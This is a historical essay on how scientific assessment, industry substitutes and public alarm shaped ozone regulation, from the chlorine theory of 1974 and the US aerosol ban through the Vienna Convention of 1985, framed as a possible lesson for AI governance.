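# How expert assessment, industry substitutes and the ozone hole produced the Montreal Protocol, and whether AI governance could follow

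## The ozone problem and two routes to regulation

In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to limit the industrial chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Later revisions turned most of those limits into complete phase-outs, and every UN member state has ratified the treaty. The UN's World Meteorological Organization says in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* that many people regard it as the most successful environmental treaty ever.

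When negotiators finished the Montreal Protocol, nobody had yet shown that the chemicals were thinning the ozone over populated countries, and for many uses industry had no replacement on sale. Explanations of why governments acted anyway usually include three factors: panels of scientists who agreed on the danger, chemical companies able to make substitutes, and the ozone hole, a severe seasonal thinning over Antarctica that British scientists reported in 1985. The explanations differ on how much each factor mattered.

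### What the ozone layer does and what destroys it

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of two. Most of it sits in the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins about 10 to 15 kilometres up, where it absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. According to *Why do we care about atmospheric ozone?*, from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the ozone layer stops all UV-C (100 to 280 nanometres), the shortest-wavelength and most dangerous kind, and most UV-B (280 to 315 nanometres), while UV-A passes through almost freely. A thinner layer mainly lets more UV-B reach the ground, which raises the risk of skin cancer and cataracts, weakens the immune system, and damages crops and aquatic life.

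Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. Manufacturers used them as propellants in spray cans, blowing agents for plastic foam and cleaners for metal and electronic parts, and almost every refrigerator and air conditioner once ran on them, according to NOAA's *What emissions from human activities lead to stratospheric ozone depletion?* Halons, related compounds that contain bromine, were used to put out fires in computer rooms, military hardware and aircraft engines.

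CFCs do not burn and hardly react with anything in the lower air, which was a large part of their appeal. James Lovelock, the independent scientist whose instrument detected them in the atmosphere, assumed that they were inert and posed no threat, as the political scientist Peter Haas recounts in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992). But the same stability lets them rise intact into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. Two reactions follow, which NOAA's *What are the chlorine and bromine reactions that destroy stratospheric ozone?* sets out:

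Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, the chlorine monoxide meets a free oxygen atom, which sunlight has split off from another molecule. The two oxygen atoms pair up and free the chlorine to start the cycle again. Chlorine is a catalyst because it brings about the reaction without being consumed. At middle and low latitudes, one chlorine atom typically destroys thousands of ozone molecules before it reacts with some other gas, and many thousands over its whole time in the stratosphere.

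Very small quantities of chlorine and bromine are therefore enough to deplete ozone. Total chlorine entering the stratosphere peaked in 1993 at 3,660 parts per trillion. Bromine is rarer, but NOAA rates it about 60 times as effective per atom at destroying ozone.

Free oxygen atoms are scarce over the poles, and related cycles cause most of the ozone loss. During the winter, reactions on the surfaces of very cold, high clouds produce large amounts of chlorine monoxide. When sunlight returns, the chlorine monoxide reacts with itself and with bromine monoxide, and ozone can disappear at 2 to 3 per cent a day.

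### Slow harm in a shared layer

The lifetime of a gas in the atmosphere is the time it takes for about 63 per cent of a release to disappear. NOAA puts it at 52 years for CFC-11, 93 for CFC-113 and 102 for CFC-12. More than a third of the CFC-12 that escaped from a spray can in 1975 will still be in the air in 2075.

The build-up is just as slow. If factories released the same amount every year, the quantity in the air would climb towards a ceiling equal to the yearly release multiplied by the gas's lifetime. After thirty years, CFC-12 would have reached only about a quarter of that ceiling. So a government that waited for visible damage before acting would already have committed itself to much more. For the same reason, the concentration keeps rising for decades after emissions are frozen. It stops rising only when emissions fall to the rate at which the atmosphere removes the gas.

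NOAA notes that once controls exist, how fast a chemical's concentration in the atmosphere falls depends on how soon after manufacture it escapes and how long it then lasts. Old refrigerators and foams keep leaking for years. Lifetime also makes a large difference. Methyl chloroform, a chlorine-containing solvent with a lifetime of five years, fell by 99 per cent between 1993 and 2020, while CFC-12 fell by 2.8 per cent.

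The ozone hole still opens every southern spring. NOAA (2026) reported that the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average extent of about 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season. The agency's scientists blamed an unusually powerful polar vortex (the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica) and still expect recovery later this century. According to the 2022 international assessment, cited by WMO, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if present policies hold. The worst damage would then be repaired nearly eighty years after the treaty. Recovery may take longer because the treaty still allows chemical plants to use ozone-depleting substances as raw material for other products. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone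 Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the delay to these exempted uses.

No country could protect the ozone above it by acting alone. CFCs last for decades and spread through the whole atmosphere, so a spray can emptied in Osaka affects the ozone above Norway as much as one emptied in Oslo. The worst thinning appeared over Antarctica, which has no industry. A government that banned CFCs on its own would have borne the full cost of the ban and received a small share of the benefit, and its citizens would have remained exposed to ozone loss caused by other countries' emissions. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 recognised ozone depletion as a global problem, in the words of WMO (2025), but it set no limits on any chemical.

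### Expert-driven and salience-driven governance

Rules for a problem like ozone depletion can come about in two ways. In expert-driven governance, specialists and officials prepare the rules with little public attention. In salience-driven governance, politicians act because the issue has become salient, meaning that the public and the press are paying close attention to it.

The two routes should produce different patterns of regulation. If experts drive the process, controls should follow the scientific findings regardless of press coverage, and cover the uses that do the most harm. If public attention drives it, controls should cluster after surges of publicity and fall first on products that people can see and name. Most real cases involve some of both, and it is hard to tell which was at work at each step.

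The best-known account of the expert route is Haas (1992), *Introduction*, which opens a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. Haas describes expert communities, which he calls "epistemic communities", as networks of professionals with recognised competence in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Members may come from different disciplines, but they share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging whether knowledge is valid, and a policy project.

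In the ozone case, members of such a community would, roughly, believe that governments should prevent the damage, accept the chlorine theory, trust certain models and measurements, and push for limits on CFCs. This definition would exclude an industry chemist who accepted the chlorine theory but wanted no regulation, and a campaigner who wanted a ban whatever the measurements showed.

Haas argues that such a community gains influence because governments are uncertain. Ministers who are unsure of their country's interests turn to people who can describe the physical process and the likely results of each choice. The advice they get is an interpretation shaped by the community's broader outlook. If members then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, their view becomes part of how those bodies routinely work and can outlast the circumstances that first made it influential.

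This demand arises mostly because a state's success may depend on what other states do and because the consequences of acting may be only partly calculable. The ozone problem involved both kinds of uncertainty. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* counts at least 192 chemical reactions and 48 light-driven processes in the stratosphere, but most models included only about 150 of these or fewer. The models projected ozone levels a hundred years ahead and were extremely sensitive to assumptions about emissions. With CFC emissions growing at 2.5 per cent a year, the projected damage to public health was 90 per cent greater than with growth of 1.2 per cent.

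In the *Introduction*, Haas says that national and international political structures limit experts' impact. He cites G. John Ikenberry's study of economic planning after the Second World War, in which specialists could agree only on matters "removed from the political whirl". On ozone, Haas goes further and gives the expert community a primary role, chiefly through its influence on the United States and on DuPont, the largest CFC producer. Other scholars dispute that reading.

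A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that draws attention to a problem and can make new rules possible. The American political scientist John Kingdon discussed such events in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a book based on interviews with people in and around the US federal government. Kingdon thought they seldom carried an issue far by themselves and worked best when they confirmed a worry that officials already had.

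Kingdon argued more broadly that policy changes when three largely separate streams meet. In the first, people recognise a condition as a problem. In the second, specialists work out proposals, often years before anyone asks for them. The third is politics, which includes elections, public mood and the balance of organised interests. When all three meet, a "policy window" opens, usually for a short time, and someone with a proposal ready has to push it through. A problem without a workable solution tends to drop off the agenda.

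Kingdon's account usefully distinguishes the role of expertise from that of alarm. It can also include the role of substitutes, since banning a refrigerant is far more practical when another one exists. But it fits the ozone case only loosely, because Kingdon was describing one national government, whereas a treaty needs enough agreement among several governments at once.

### Dates and actors

| Date | Event | Limits on the chemicals |
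|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, publish the theory that CFCs destroy ozone | None |
| 1978 | The United States bans CFCs in most spray cans | National |
| March 1985 | Governments adopt the Vienna Convention, a framework convention: it sets up cooperation and leaves binding limits to later protocols | No worldwide limits |
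| May 1985 | Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey report the ozone hole in *Nature* | No worldwide limits |
| September 1987 | Governments agree the Montreal Protocol | First worldwide limits, including a halving of CFCs in stages |
| March 1988 | A NASA-led panel reports ozone losses over the northern mid-latitudes; DuPont says that it will stop making CFCs | No change to the treaty |
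| 1990 | Governments revise the Protocol in London | Full phase-out of CFCs |
| 2016 | Governments adopt the Kigali Amendment | Phase-down of HFCs, substitutes that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate |

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) convened the negotiations, and its head, the Egyptian scientist Mostafa Tolba, pressed governments for strong controls. The diplomat Richard Benedick led the State Department's negotiations for the United States, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), under Lee Thomas, supplied much of the case for regulation. The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, was the other major producer. Its members had to agree on a common position, and *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* describes a committee that worked by consensus, so Britain could block stricter proposals.

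NASA, the US space agency, ran ozone-measuring satellites and organised much of the scientific assessment, a joint review in which many scientists state what is known, what is uncertain and how large the effects may be. The latest such review, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), draws on hundreds of experts, and its full report is due at the end of 2026. The chemical producers paid for their own research through a trade association, while a lobby group, the Alliance for a Responsible CFC Policy, represented companies that made or used CFCs.

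The order of events rules out the simplest accounts of what expertise, substitutes and alarm each contributed. The report of the ozone hole came seven years after the American spray-can ban and two months after the Vienna Convention, so it cannot explain either. The chlorine theory was thirteen years old when governments met in Montreal, so good science alone did not quickly produce a treaty. DuPont announced its withdrawal from CFCs six months after the treaty, so the largest producer was still in the market when governments agreed to limits. Whether AI governance could follow a similar path depends on which of the three a treaty can do without. The first evidence on that comes from the 1970s, when Americans began to worry about aerosol sprays such as deodorant.

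## The spray-can alarm of the 1970s and the American aerosol ban

The idea that chlorine could destroy ozone came from research on the exhaust of NASA's rockets. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, who were doing this research at the University of Michigan, worked out in 1973 that chlorine in the stratosphere could start a chain reaction that would destroy ozone for decades. Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, recalls that scientists then believed very little free chlorine existed at that height. The reaction would therefore matter little unless there was a large source of chlorine.

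In June 1974, Molina and Rowland asked in *Nature* what eventually happens to CFCs. The quantities that Lovelock and others had measured in the lower air roughly matched everything industry had produced so far, so nothing seemed to be removing them. CFCs barely dissolve in water, so rain does not wash them out, and the sunlight that reaches the lower air lacks the short wavelengths that break them apart. Molina and Rowland calculated that the gases would last 40 to 150 years before ultraviolet light split them in the stratosphere, mostly at heights of 20 to 40 kilometres. At a constant rate of production, their concentration would climb to 10 to 30 times its level at the time.

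Molina and Rowland compared chlorine with nitrogen oxides, which chemists already believed to be an important natural control on ozone. Once the build-up was complete, CFCs would release chlorine atoms at roughly the rate at which natural processes supply nitric oxide, and the chlorine cycle could run considerably faster than the nitrogen oxide cycle. The paper gave no percentage for the ozone that CFCs would destroy, but Molina and Rowland warned that any loss would probably keep growing for some time after it was first observed.

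Other groups could check the claim quickly because more than a dozen had already estimated how much ozone a fleet of supersonic airliners would destroy. According to *Fluorocarbons and the stratosphere* (Lubkin 1975), several of them added chlorine to their models and got results that agreed within a factor of about two, some of which implied an eventual ozone loss of 7 per cent or more. When the alarm began, nobody had published a measurement of any chlorine compound in the stratosphere. By late 1975, measurements from balloons and aircraft had shown that CFC concentrations fell with height much as the theory predicted, but none had shown CFCs reducing ozone. Ozone over the middle latitudes varies by about 25 per cent between seasons, which would easily hide a loss of 1 per cent.

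### The boycott and the industry's reply

The public reacted before better measurements were available. Andersen, Rockström and colleagues give a timeline in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*. In September 1974 Rowland and Molina called for a boycott of CFC sprays. In November the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to ban them. By February 1975 the subject was familiar enough to feature in the popular television comedy *All in the Family*, where viewers heard that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer and kill everyone. Oregon passed a ban in June, to take effect in 1977, and New York required a warning label in August.

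The chemical manufacturers attacked the hypothesis as unproven. On 30 June 1975 DuPont took almost a full page in *The New York Times* to argue that no experimental evidence showed CFCs had depleted ozone. The company promised to stop making any compound that "reputable evidence" showed to be a health hazard. It said that definitive information would take three years to gather and that no significant harm would occur in the meantime. The world's 19 CFC manufacturers were also paying for research through a joint panel under a DuPont scientist. Lubkin puts their commitments at $1 million to $1.2 million by the end of 1975, against $14.2 million the federal government was spending in that fiscal year alone.

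Companies that filled and sold spray cans had less reason to defend CFCs because they could buy a different propellant. The household products company S. C. Johnson announced in June 1975 that it would drop CFCs from its sprays, and Bristol Myers, Mennen and Sherwin Williams followed in July. In August, makers of CFC-free sprays began advertising against their competitors' propellant.

American use of CFCs in aerosols fell steeply before any federal ban took effect. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) puts CFC releases from aerosols at 511 million pounds (232,000 tonnes) in 1973 and about 300 million pounds (136,000 tonnes) in 1977, a drop of about 41 per cent. Andersen and colleagues, several of whom later held posts under the Montreal Protocol, credit the boycott. It probably contributed, but so did price and the prospect of regulation.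 Sprays without CFCs typically sold for 8 to 19 cents less, and Oregon's legislation gave companies reason to expect further restrictions. The figures don't show how much of the drop came from shoppers refusing CFC sprays and how much from manufacturers switching for their own reasons.

### From the academy's report to the ban

The federal government acted later than the states and the brands. In June 1975 a federal task force called CFC releases a "legitimate cause for concern" and recommended restrictions, but only if a study by the National Academy of Sciences confirmed its view. The academy reported in September 1976 that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and affect ozone, but its committee suggested allowing up to two more years for research before any restrictions.

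Three agencies then acted together. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulated about 85 per cent of the products concerned, including deodorants and hair sprays, while the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulated the rest. CPSC granted the environmentalists' petition, though it later left the ban on its own products to EPA. FDA ordered warning labels in April 1977, and in May the agencies proposed to end non-essential uses.

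When it announced that proposal, CPSC said that Americans bought 2.4 billion aerosol cans a year and that the ban would affect between a third and a half of them. Most of the others already used different propellants. The agencies expected to eliminate about 60 per cent of American CFC emissions. EPA estimated that the aerosol industry might lose $169 million to $267 million a year for four years, while consumers might save $58 million to $240 million a year.

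The FDA's final rule of 17 March 1978, preserved in the Reagan Library's *Stratospheric Ozone I* (2024), records the objections and the agency's replies. One manufacturer wanted more time for research, and other opponents suggested delays of up to three years. They pointed out that nobody had confirmed the models by observing a loss of ozone, that aerosol use was already falling, and that monitoring might catch any depletion early enough to limit it. One commenter argued that the ozone layer would repair itself, since thinner ozone lets more ultraviolet light through to make new ozone lower down. The FDA answered that the models already included this effect and that it offset only part of the loss.

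The American Chemical Society objected to the proposal as the first regulation to rest on an "unverified scientific projection" and "a very dangerous precedent". The FDA conceded that the science was incomplete, but replied that the law did not require it to wait for actual injury. It argued that the best available estimates showed a loss of ozone, that the consequences were unacceptable, and that nobody could say when the remaining questions would be settled. The agency promised to suspend or withdraw the rule if new research cleared CFCs. It also set the first deadline just after the academy's two-year allowance ran out.

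Manufacturers had to stop making CFCs for most aerosols on 15 October 1978 and stop filling cans with them on 15 December. From 15 April 1979 companies could no longer ship the remaining stock between states, though shops could sell what they had. Asthma inhalers, contraceptive foams, some insecticides and certain electrical and aircraft-maintenance sprays were exempt. The rules covered only propellants. EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1993) notes that companies could still put CFCs in sprays as solvents or active ingredients. According to the Federal Register (1993), aerosols made up more than half of American CFC consumption in the mid-1970s, and the ban cut that use by about 95 per cent despite these exceptions.

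In August 1977 Congress wrote the precautionary approach into the Clean Air Act. The amendments directed the head of EPA to propose controls on any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and thereby endanger public health or welfare. EPA had to consider feasibility and cost, but it did not have to show that ozone had declined or that anyone had become ill. The agencies had proposed the aerosol ban three months earlier under other laws, FDA under food and drug law and EPA under the Toxic Substances Control Act. The new standard mattered more for refrigeration, foams and solvents, which the ban did not cover.

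Public alarm can explain why Oregon and the spray-can brands acted in 1975, more than a year before the academy reported. It explains the federal decision less well, because the agencies waited for the academy's findings and built their case on them. Either public alarm or expert assessment could explain the choice of spray cans as the target, since they were both the best-known use of CFCs and the largest source of emissions.

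### Bans abroad and the European capacity cap

Sweden announced a ban on CFC sprays in December 1977, three months before the final American rule, and began to apply it in mid-1979. Norway also banned them. Canada first obtained voluntary cuts from industry and then adopted its own ban.

The European Community chose a weaker measure. The *Council Decision of 26 March 1980 concerning chlorofluorocarbons in the environment* (Council of the European Communities, 1980) required member states to prevent any increase in the capacity to produce CFC-11 and CFC-12, and to cut their use in aerosols by at least 30 per cent from the 1976 level by the end of 1981. Neither requirement was demanding. European aerosol use had already fallen by 23 per cent in 1979.

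The capacity cap still allowed producers to increase output. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 15 November 1982 on the consolidation of precautionary measures* (1982) capped total capacity at 480,000 tonnes a year. Producers had made about 300,000 tonnes in 1981, so they could have raised output by 60 per cent without breaking the rule.

The European Commission's *Chlorofluorocarbons in the environment* (1985) shows the effect in its sales figures. Between 1976 and 1984, annual aerosol use of the two gases fell by about 62,000 tonnes, while use in foam plastics rose by 27,000 tonnes, exports by 20,000, and refrigeration, solvents and other uses by almost 9,000. Production in 1984 was therefore only 1.3 per cent below that of 1976. The decisions did not cover CFC-113 and CFC-114, used largely as solvents, and their output more than doubled. European producers made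 about 7 per cent more of the four gases combined in 1984 than in 1976.

European officials gave both economic and scientific reasons for regulating cautiously. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the consolidation of precautionary measures* (1981) describes Community policy as a balance between prevention and the effect on industry and jobs. Its *Chlorofluorocarbons on the Environment* (1980) compared American and British studies and found that their calculations differed little, but that the British had less confidence in models that reduced the atmosphere to a single vertical column. The Commission cited a British estimate that a four-year delay in stopping emissions would raise the peak ozone loss only from 0.5 to 0.6 per cent, and concluded that governments could reasonably wait five years.

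Benedick, who negotiated against the Community, attributes its position largely to the "self-serving data" of ICI, Atochem and Hoechst, the main British, French and German producers. The scientific doubts were not merely a cover for commercial interests, but the companies did have exports to lose. A quarter of their CFC-11 and CFC-12 sales went outside the Community in 1976, and almost a third in 1984.

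### Why no treaty followed

Government officials met to discuss joint action in Washington in April 1977 and in West Germany in December 1978, but the second meeting produced only recommendations, including a significant cut in CFC use as a precaution. Few governments had reason to go further. The American ban did not apply to producers in Europe or Japan and gave them no reason to accept limits on their own sales.

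The American ban was also a poor model for a treaty covering all uses of CFCs, because it controlled the use that was easiest to give up. Spray-can makers could switch to hydrocarbon propellants or mechanical pumps, which were already on the market and often cheaper. Manufacturers of refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam had no replacement as ready or as cheap.

Those other uses kept growing. *Production and Atmospheric Release*, published by the secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), covers the chemical companies that reported their output. It shows their production of CFC-11 falling from 369,700 tonnes in 1974 to 271,400 in 1982, then rising to 382,100 in 1987. Their production of CFC-12 fell from 442,800 tonnes to 328,000 and then rose to 424,700 over the same years. The table combines the two gases. Its yearly sales figures are the differences between the published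 cumulative totals, and they add up to slightly more than production.

| CFC-11 and CFC-12, thousand tonnes a year | 1974 | 1982 | 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 813 | 599 | 807 |
| Sales for aerosols, open-cell foam and other uses | 626 | 314 | 356 |
| Sales for closed-cell foam, mainly insulation | 72 | 118 | 220 |
| Sales for refrigeration and air conditioning | 131 | 180 | 247 |

By 1987 production had returned to within 1 per cent of its 1974 level. Sales in the group that includes aerosols were still 43 per cent lower, but sales for closed-cell foam had tripled. The table leaves out CFC-113, which, according to Andersen and colleagues, producers promoted to aerospace and electronics firms as aerosol sales declined.

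Many Americans thought the problem was solved once spray cans had changed, though the evidence for this is mostly indirect. The boycott had given people a way to act on ozone, but after 1978 they had little left to boycott. Few shoppers knew what the foam in refrigerator walls contained, and fewer could choose a different foam. In October 1978 EPA expected to decide within about a year whether to control refrigerants and other commercial uses, but its chronology of CFC rules has no entry between the aerosol ban of March 1978 and the signing of the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

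## Scientific assessments and the Vienna Convention without controls

While Americans were giving up CFC sprays, UNEP was trying to get governments to pool their research. In March 1977 it brought experts together in Washington to review what was known about the ozone layer and divide up the remaining research, according to UNEP's *Ozone Layer Proceedings of Meeting of Experts* (1979). The meeting produced the World Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer, which called for intensive research and monitoring but did not limit emissions, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2025) recounts. In May UNEP's Governing Council, made up of member states, set up a Co-ordinating Committee on the Ozone Layer to keep the science under review.

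The council first called for cuts in April 1980, when it recommended that governments significantly reduce their use of CFC-11 and CFC-12 and allow no increase in the capacity to produce them. In May 1981 it decided to prepare a framework convention and gave the drafting to a working group. UNEP's *Final Report of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1985) lists seven meetings between January 1982 and January 1985, with experts from 50 states attending at least one session. Finland, Norway and Sweden submitted the first draft of the convention and later proposed an annex to limit CFCs.

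### Why the forecasts rose and then fell

The best-known American forecasts came from the National Research Council, the operating arm of the National Academy of Sciences. Each estimated how much ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC releases continued at a constant rate.

| Academy report | Forecast of eventual ozone loss |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 2 to 20 per cent, with a best estimate of about 7 |
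| 1979 | 16.5 per cent |
| 1982 | 5 to 9 per cent |
| 1984 | 2 to 4 per cent |

*Aerosol Sprays Timing the Phaseout*, in Resources, reports that the 1976 panel expected ozone loss to start slowly, reaching 3.5 per cent after fifty years. Jacobs (1980), in *New assessments of ozone depletion*, writes that the 1979 panel predicted a much larger loss and expected half of it within thirty years. Jacobs gives the 1976 estimate as 7.5 per cent, so the forecast had more than doubled in three years. He also mentions a British government report that questioned whether such figures meant much when ozone depletion was so poorly understood.

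New laboratory measurements caused most of these changes. In 1977 chemists found that a reaction involving nitric oxide was much faster than they had assumed. With the new rate, the models produced more hydroxyl, a reactive fragment of the water molecule. Hydroxyl frees chlorine from hydrogen chloride, a compound that does not attack ozone, so the forecast ozone loss rose. Around 1981, measurements of other reactions showed that hydroxyl disappears faster than it did in the models. With the corrected rates, more chlorine stayed in hydrogen chloride, and the forecast loss fell.

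Robert Watson, a British chemist who managed NASA's upper-atmosphere research, explained the fall in predicted ozone loss to the treaty negotiators in October 1984. UNEP's *Report of the Working Group on Its Work* (1984) summarises his briefing. The models of about 1979 predicted an eventual ozone loss of 18 per cent if CFC production stayed at its 1977 rate and no other gas changed. The latest models predicted a loss of 3 to 5 per cent for the same emissions, entirely because knowledge of the chemistry had improved.

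Other gases lowered the forecast ozone loss further. Methane and carbon dioxide were increasing, and both tend to raise total ozone. Methane converts active chlorine into hydrogen chloride, while carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere and slows the reactions that destroy ozone. Watson said that if these gases and nitrous oxide kept rising at current rates, CFC emissions would have to grow by 3 per cent a year to reduce total ozone by 3.5 per cent by 2050. At that rate, annual emissions would be about seven times as high by then.

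But Watson also described a danger that did not show in the average forecasts. Nitrogen oxides hold part of the stratosphere's chlorine in an inactive form. If chlorine became about as abundant as the nitrogen oxides, they could no longer hold the excess, and ozone would fall much faster. The models predicted ozone losses of more than 10 per cent once chlorine reached 15 to 20 parts per billion, if methane and nitrous oxide stayed constant. That was at least four times the peak that chlorine reached in 1993. If the other gases kept increasing, CFC growth of more than 3 per cent a year could cause the same losses. Delegates came to call this possibility the "chlorine catastrophe".

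The measurements were not yet conclusive. The total amount of ozone overhead showed no trend between 1970 and 1980. Ozone at 32 to 40 kilometres had declined roughly as the models predicted, but Watson warned that both the observations and the calculations were uncertain. The models also predicted more ozone lower down, which could hide a loss higher up and might affect the climate.

The lower forecasts helped delegates who opposed controls. In the discussion that followed, several experts said no protocol was needed. One argued that the evidence was too weak to single out CFCs, and others questioned whether ozone would decline at all in the long run. Another expert thought market forces alone might reduce CFC use, because an American study had found substitute propellants cheaper. But one expert replied that governments often have to make environmental decisions before they are certain.

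The repeated revisions also gave governments little reason to think that the latest estimate would last. The 1979 forecast of 16.5 per cent had fallen by at least three quarters within five years. Tolba (1985), in *Facing a Distant Threat*, complained that scientific understanding could change between one meeting of the working group and the next. Yet the lower forecasts still depended on future emissions, and production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 had risen by about 7 per cent in 1983.

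### A single international assessment

Watson thought the number of scientific reports was an obstacle. The sociologist Reiner Grundmann (2002), in *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists*, lists six separate assessments from the early 1980s, commissioned by the European Community, NASA, the American academy, UNEP, WMO and the British government. Watson told Grundmann in a 1994 interview that "industry and other people" dwelt on the differences between the reports and overlooked what they had in common. A single international assessment would make that harder.

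The Belgian atmospheric scientist Guy Brasseur noted in *Causes and effects of stratospheric ozone reduction* (1983), his review of the academy's 1982 report, that official bodies had sometimes disagreed sharply. Some of the disagreement probably arose because two panels working a year apart could be using different reaction rates.

Scientific assessments already showed signs of a more unified approach. According to the preface to the National Research Council's *Causes and Effects of Stratospheric Ozone Reduction* (1982), EPA commissioned the study because the Clean Air Act required the agency to report to Congress every two years. EPA then gave the committees extra time to use the results of an international workshop organised by WMO and three American agencies. The academy's chemists therefore worked partly from drafts of a report that scientists from several countries had prepared together.

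Watson's project began in 1984 and became *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*. About 150 scientists worked on it for more than a year under American leadership. Benedick describes a finished study of three volumes and nearly 1,100 pages, plus 86 pages of references. NASA and NOAA led the work, together with WMO, UNEP, the US Federal Aviation Administration, the West German research ministry and the European Commission. Four of the six bodies on Grundmann's list now backed the same report, if the Commission is counted as the Community. European officials could no longer dismiss the report so easily as an American document, because the Commission had helped to sponsor it.

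The main conclusion about CFCs was that ozone loss would depend on how fast emissions grew. With methane, carbon dioxide and nitrous oxide rising at their recent rates, the models predicted a loss of less than 3 per cent over the next seventy years if CFC emissions grew by no more than 1.5 per cent a year. If they grew by 3 per cent a year, the loss would reach about 10 per cent by then and would still be increasing. Negotiators could now ask how fast CFC use was likely to grow and whether they were willing to take the risk, which was more useful than asking which of the old forecasts was right.

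The assessment could not show that CFCs were already thinning the ozone layer over populated countries. Thirty years of records showed no statistically significant loss at middle latitudes. The few measurements of UV-B at the ground showed a decrease, whereas ozone loss should cause an increase. The models also could not explain the ozone hole, which became known while the assessment was under way. Scientists had agreed on a statement of the risk, but the case for controls still rested on predictions.

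WMO published the volumes in 1986, too late for the Vienna conference of March 1985. The negotiators there had only Watson's briefing, the latest summary from UNEP's committee and the older reports. Grundmann doubts that assessments drove policy in any case.

### The Toronto Group and the European cap

By late 1984 most of the convention's text was settled, and the main dispute was over a protocol to control CFCs. Canada, Finland, Norway, Sweden and the United States had submitted a joint draft. They became known as the Toronto Group, after the city where they had met, and by January 1985 Canada was speaking for six countries. Their revised draft let each country choose one of four options:

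- cut the use of CFCs in aerosols by 80 per cent within four years, and bring exports under the same limit within six;
- ban all non-essential aerosol uses within four years, and exports for those uses within six;
- cut aerosol use by 70 per cent within four years and freeze total capacity to produce CFCs;
- cut total CFC use by 20 per cent within four years.

Each country would measure its cuts from its year of highest use. The American spray-can ban had already achieved the domestic cut that the first option called for, and Canada, Norway and Sweden had also acted against aerosols. The American delegate openly called this an advantage because the protocol would "reward past action".

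The European Community's draft would have banned any increase in production capacity for CFC-11 and CFC-12 and required a 30 per cent cut in aerosol use from the 1976 level. The Community had imposed both measures on its own members in 1980, and its producers still had so much idle capacity that the cap would barely have limited their production for years. The proposal also left out CFC-113, CFC-114 and the halons.

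Each side saw what was wrong with the other's plan. The American delegate argued that the cap was so high that irreparable damage might occur before it had any effect. Once it took effect, he said, countries would have to cut essential uses that were hard to replace. He also objected that it would freeze market shares, which would disadvantage developing countries. Canada's delegate added that a worldwide cap could transfer large sums from developing countries to CFC producers in rich ones.

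The Community's delegate answered that the Toronto plan was little more than an aerosol ban and would do nothing about refrigeration, foam and solvents, where CFC use was growing. The European chemical manufacturers' federation made the same point with calculations by Brasseur and a colleague, Anne de Rudder. In their model, the threat remained distant even if CFC use grew significantly. A capacity cap would contain the threat if growth continued, while an aerosol ban would add little to the cap and would not be enough by itself.

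By this stage the two sides were relying on much the same science. Canada and the United States cited the risk of a sudden collapse in ozone as a reason for immediate cuts, while the Community cited it as a reason for a permanent ceiling. A stronger protocol could have combined a lower ceiling with early cuts, as the third Toronto option partly did. But this would have required the Community to change its aerosol industry quickly and the United States to accept limits on the uses it had left alone since 1978.

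The Toronto Group preferred to target aerosols largely because its members had found them cheap to replace. Canada's delegate cited the low cost of substitutes in support of the group's call for other countries to do the same.

The working group could not choose between the two plans and sent both to Vienna as alternative texts. It also lacked data on world production, capacity and use, which several experts considered essential. Neither the chemical manufacturers nor UNEP had managed to obtain these figures from countries outside the industry's reporting system.

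### What governments agreed in Vienna

Thirty-six states took part in the conference of 18 to 22 March 1985. UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1985) lists the chemical manufacturers' federation, the International Chamber of Commerce and the European aerosol association as observers, but no environmental group. This suggests that the subject attracted little attention outside government and industry.

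Tolba told the delegates that they faced a "distant threat". He said that earlier agreements on endangered species and coastal seas had followed visible damage, whereas this one would come before the damage.

The convention requires its parties to take "appropriate measures" against human activities that harm the ozone layer or are likely to. The word "likely" allows action before anyone has proved harm. The parties must also cooperate in research and monitoring, exchange information about substitutes, and work towards protocols with agreed measures. But each government decides what is appropriate, and the convention contains no limit on CFCs and no date for setting one.

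The convention's lack of controls made it easy to accept, even for Britain. Six days after the conference, the minister William Waldegrave told Parliament that Britain expected to sign shortly (Hansard, 1985). He described the convention as fully compatible with the European Community's policy of preventing environmental damage.

The supporters of controls won a separate resolution on a CFC protocol. Central College's *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), which draws on Benedick's history of the negotiations, recounts that European industry opposed the resolution and many governments were unenthusiastic. Denmark, West Germany and the Netherlands supported it despite the Community's common position, and Tolba rallied developing countries.

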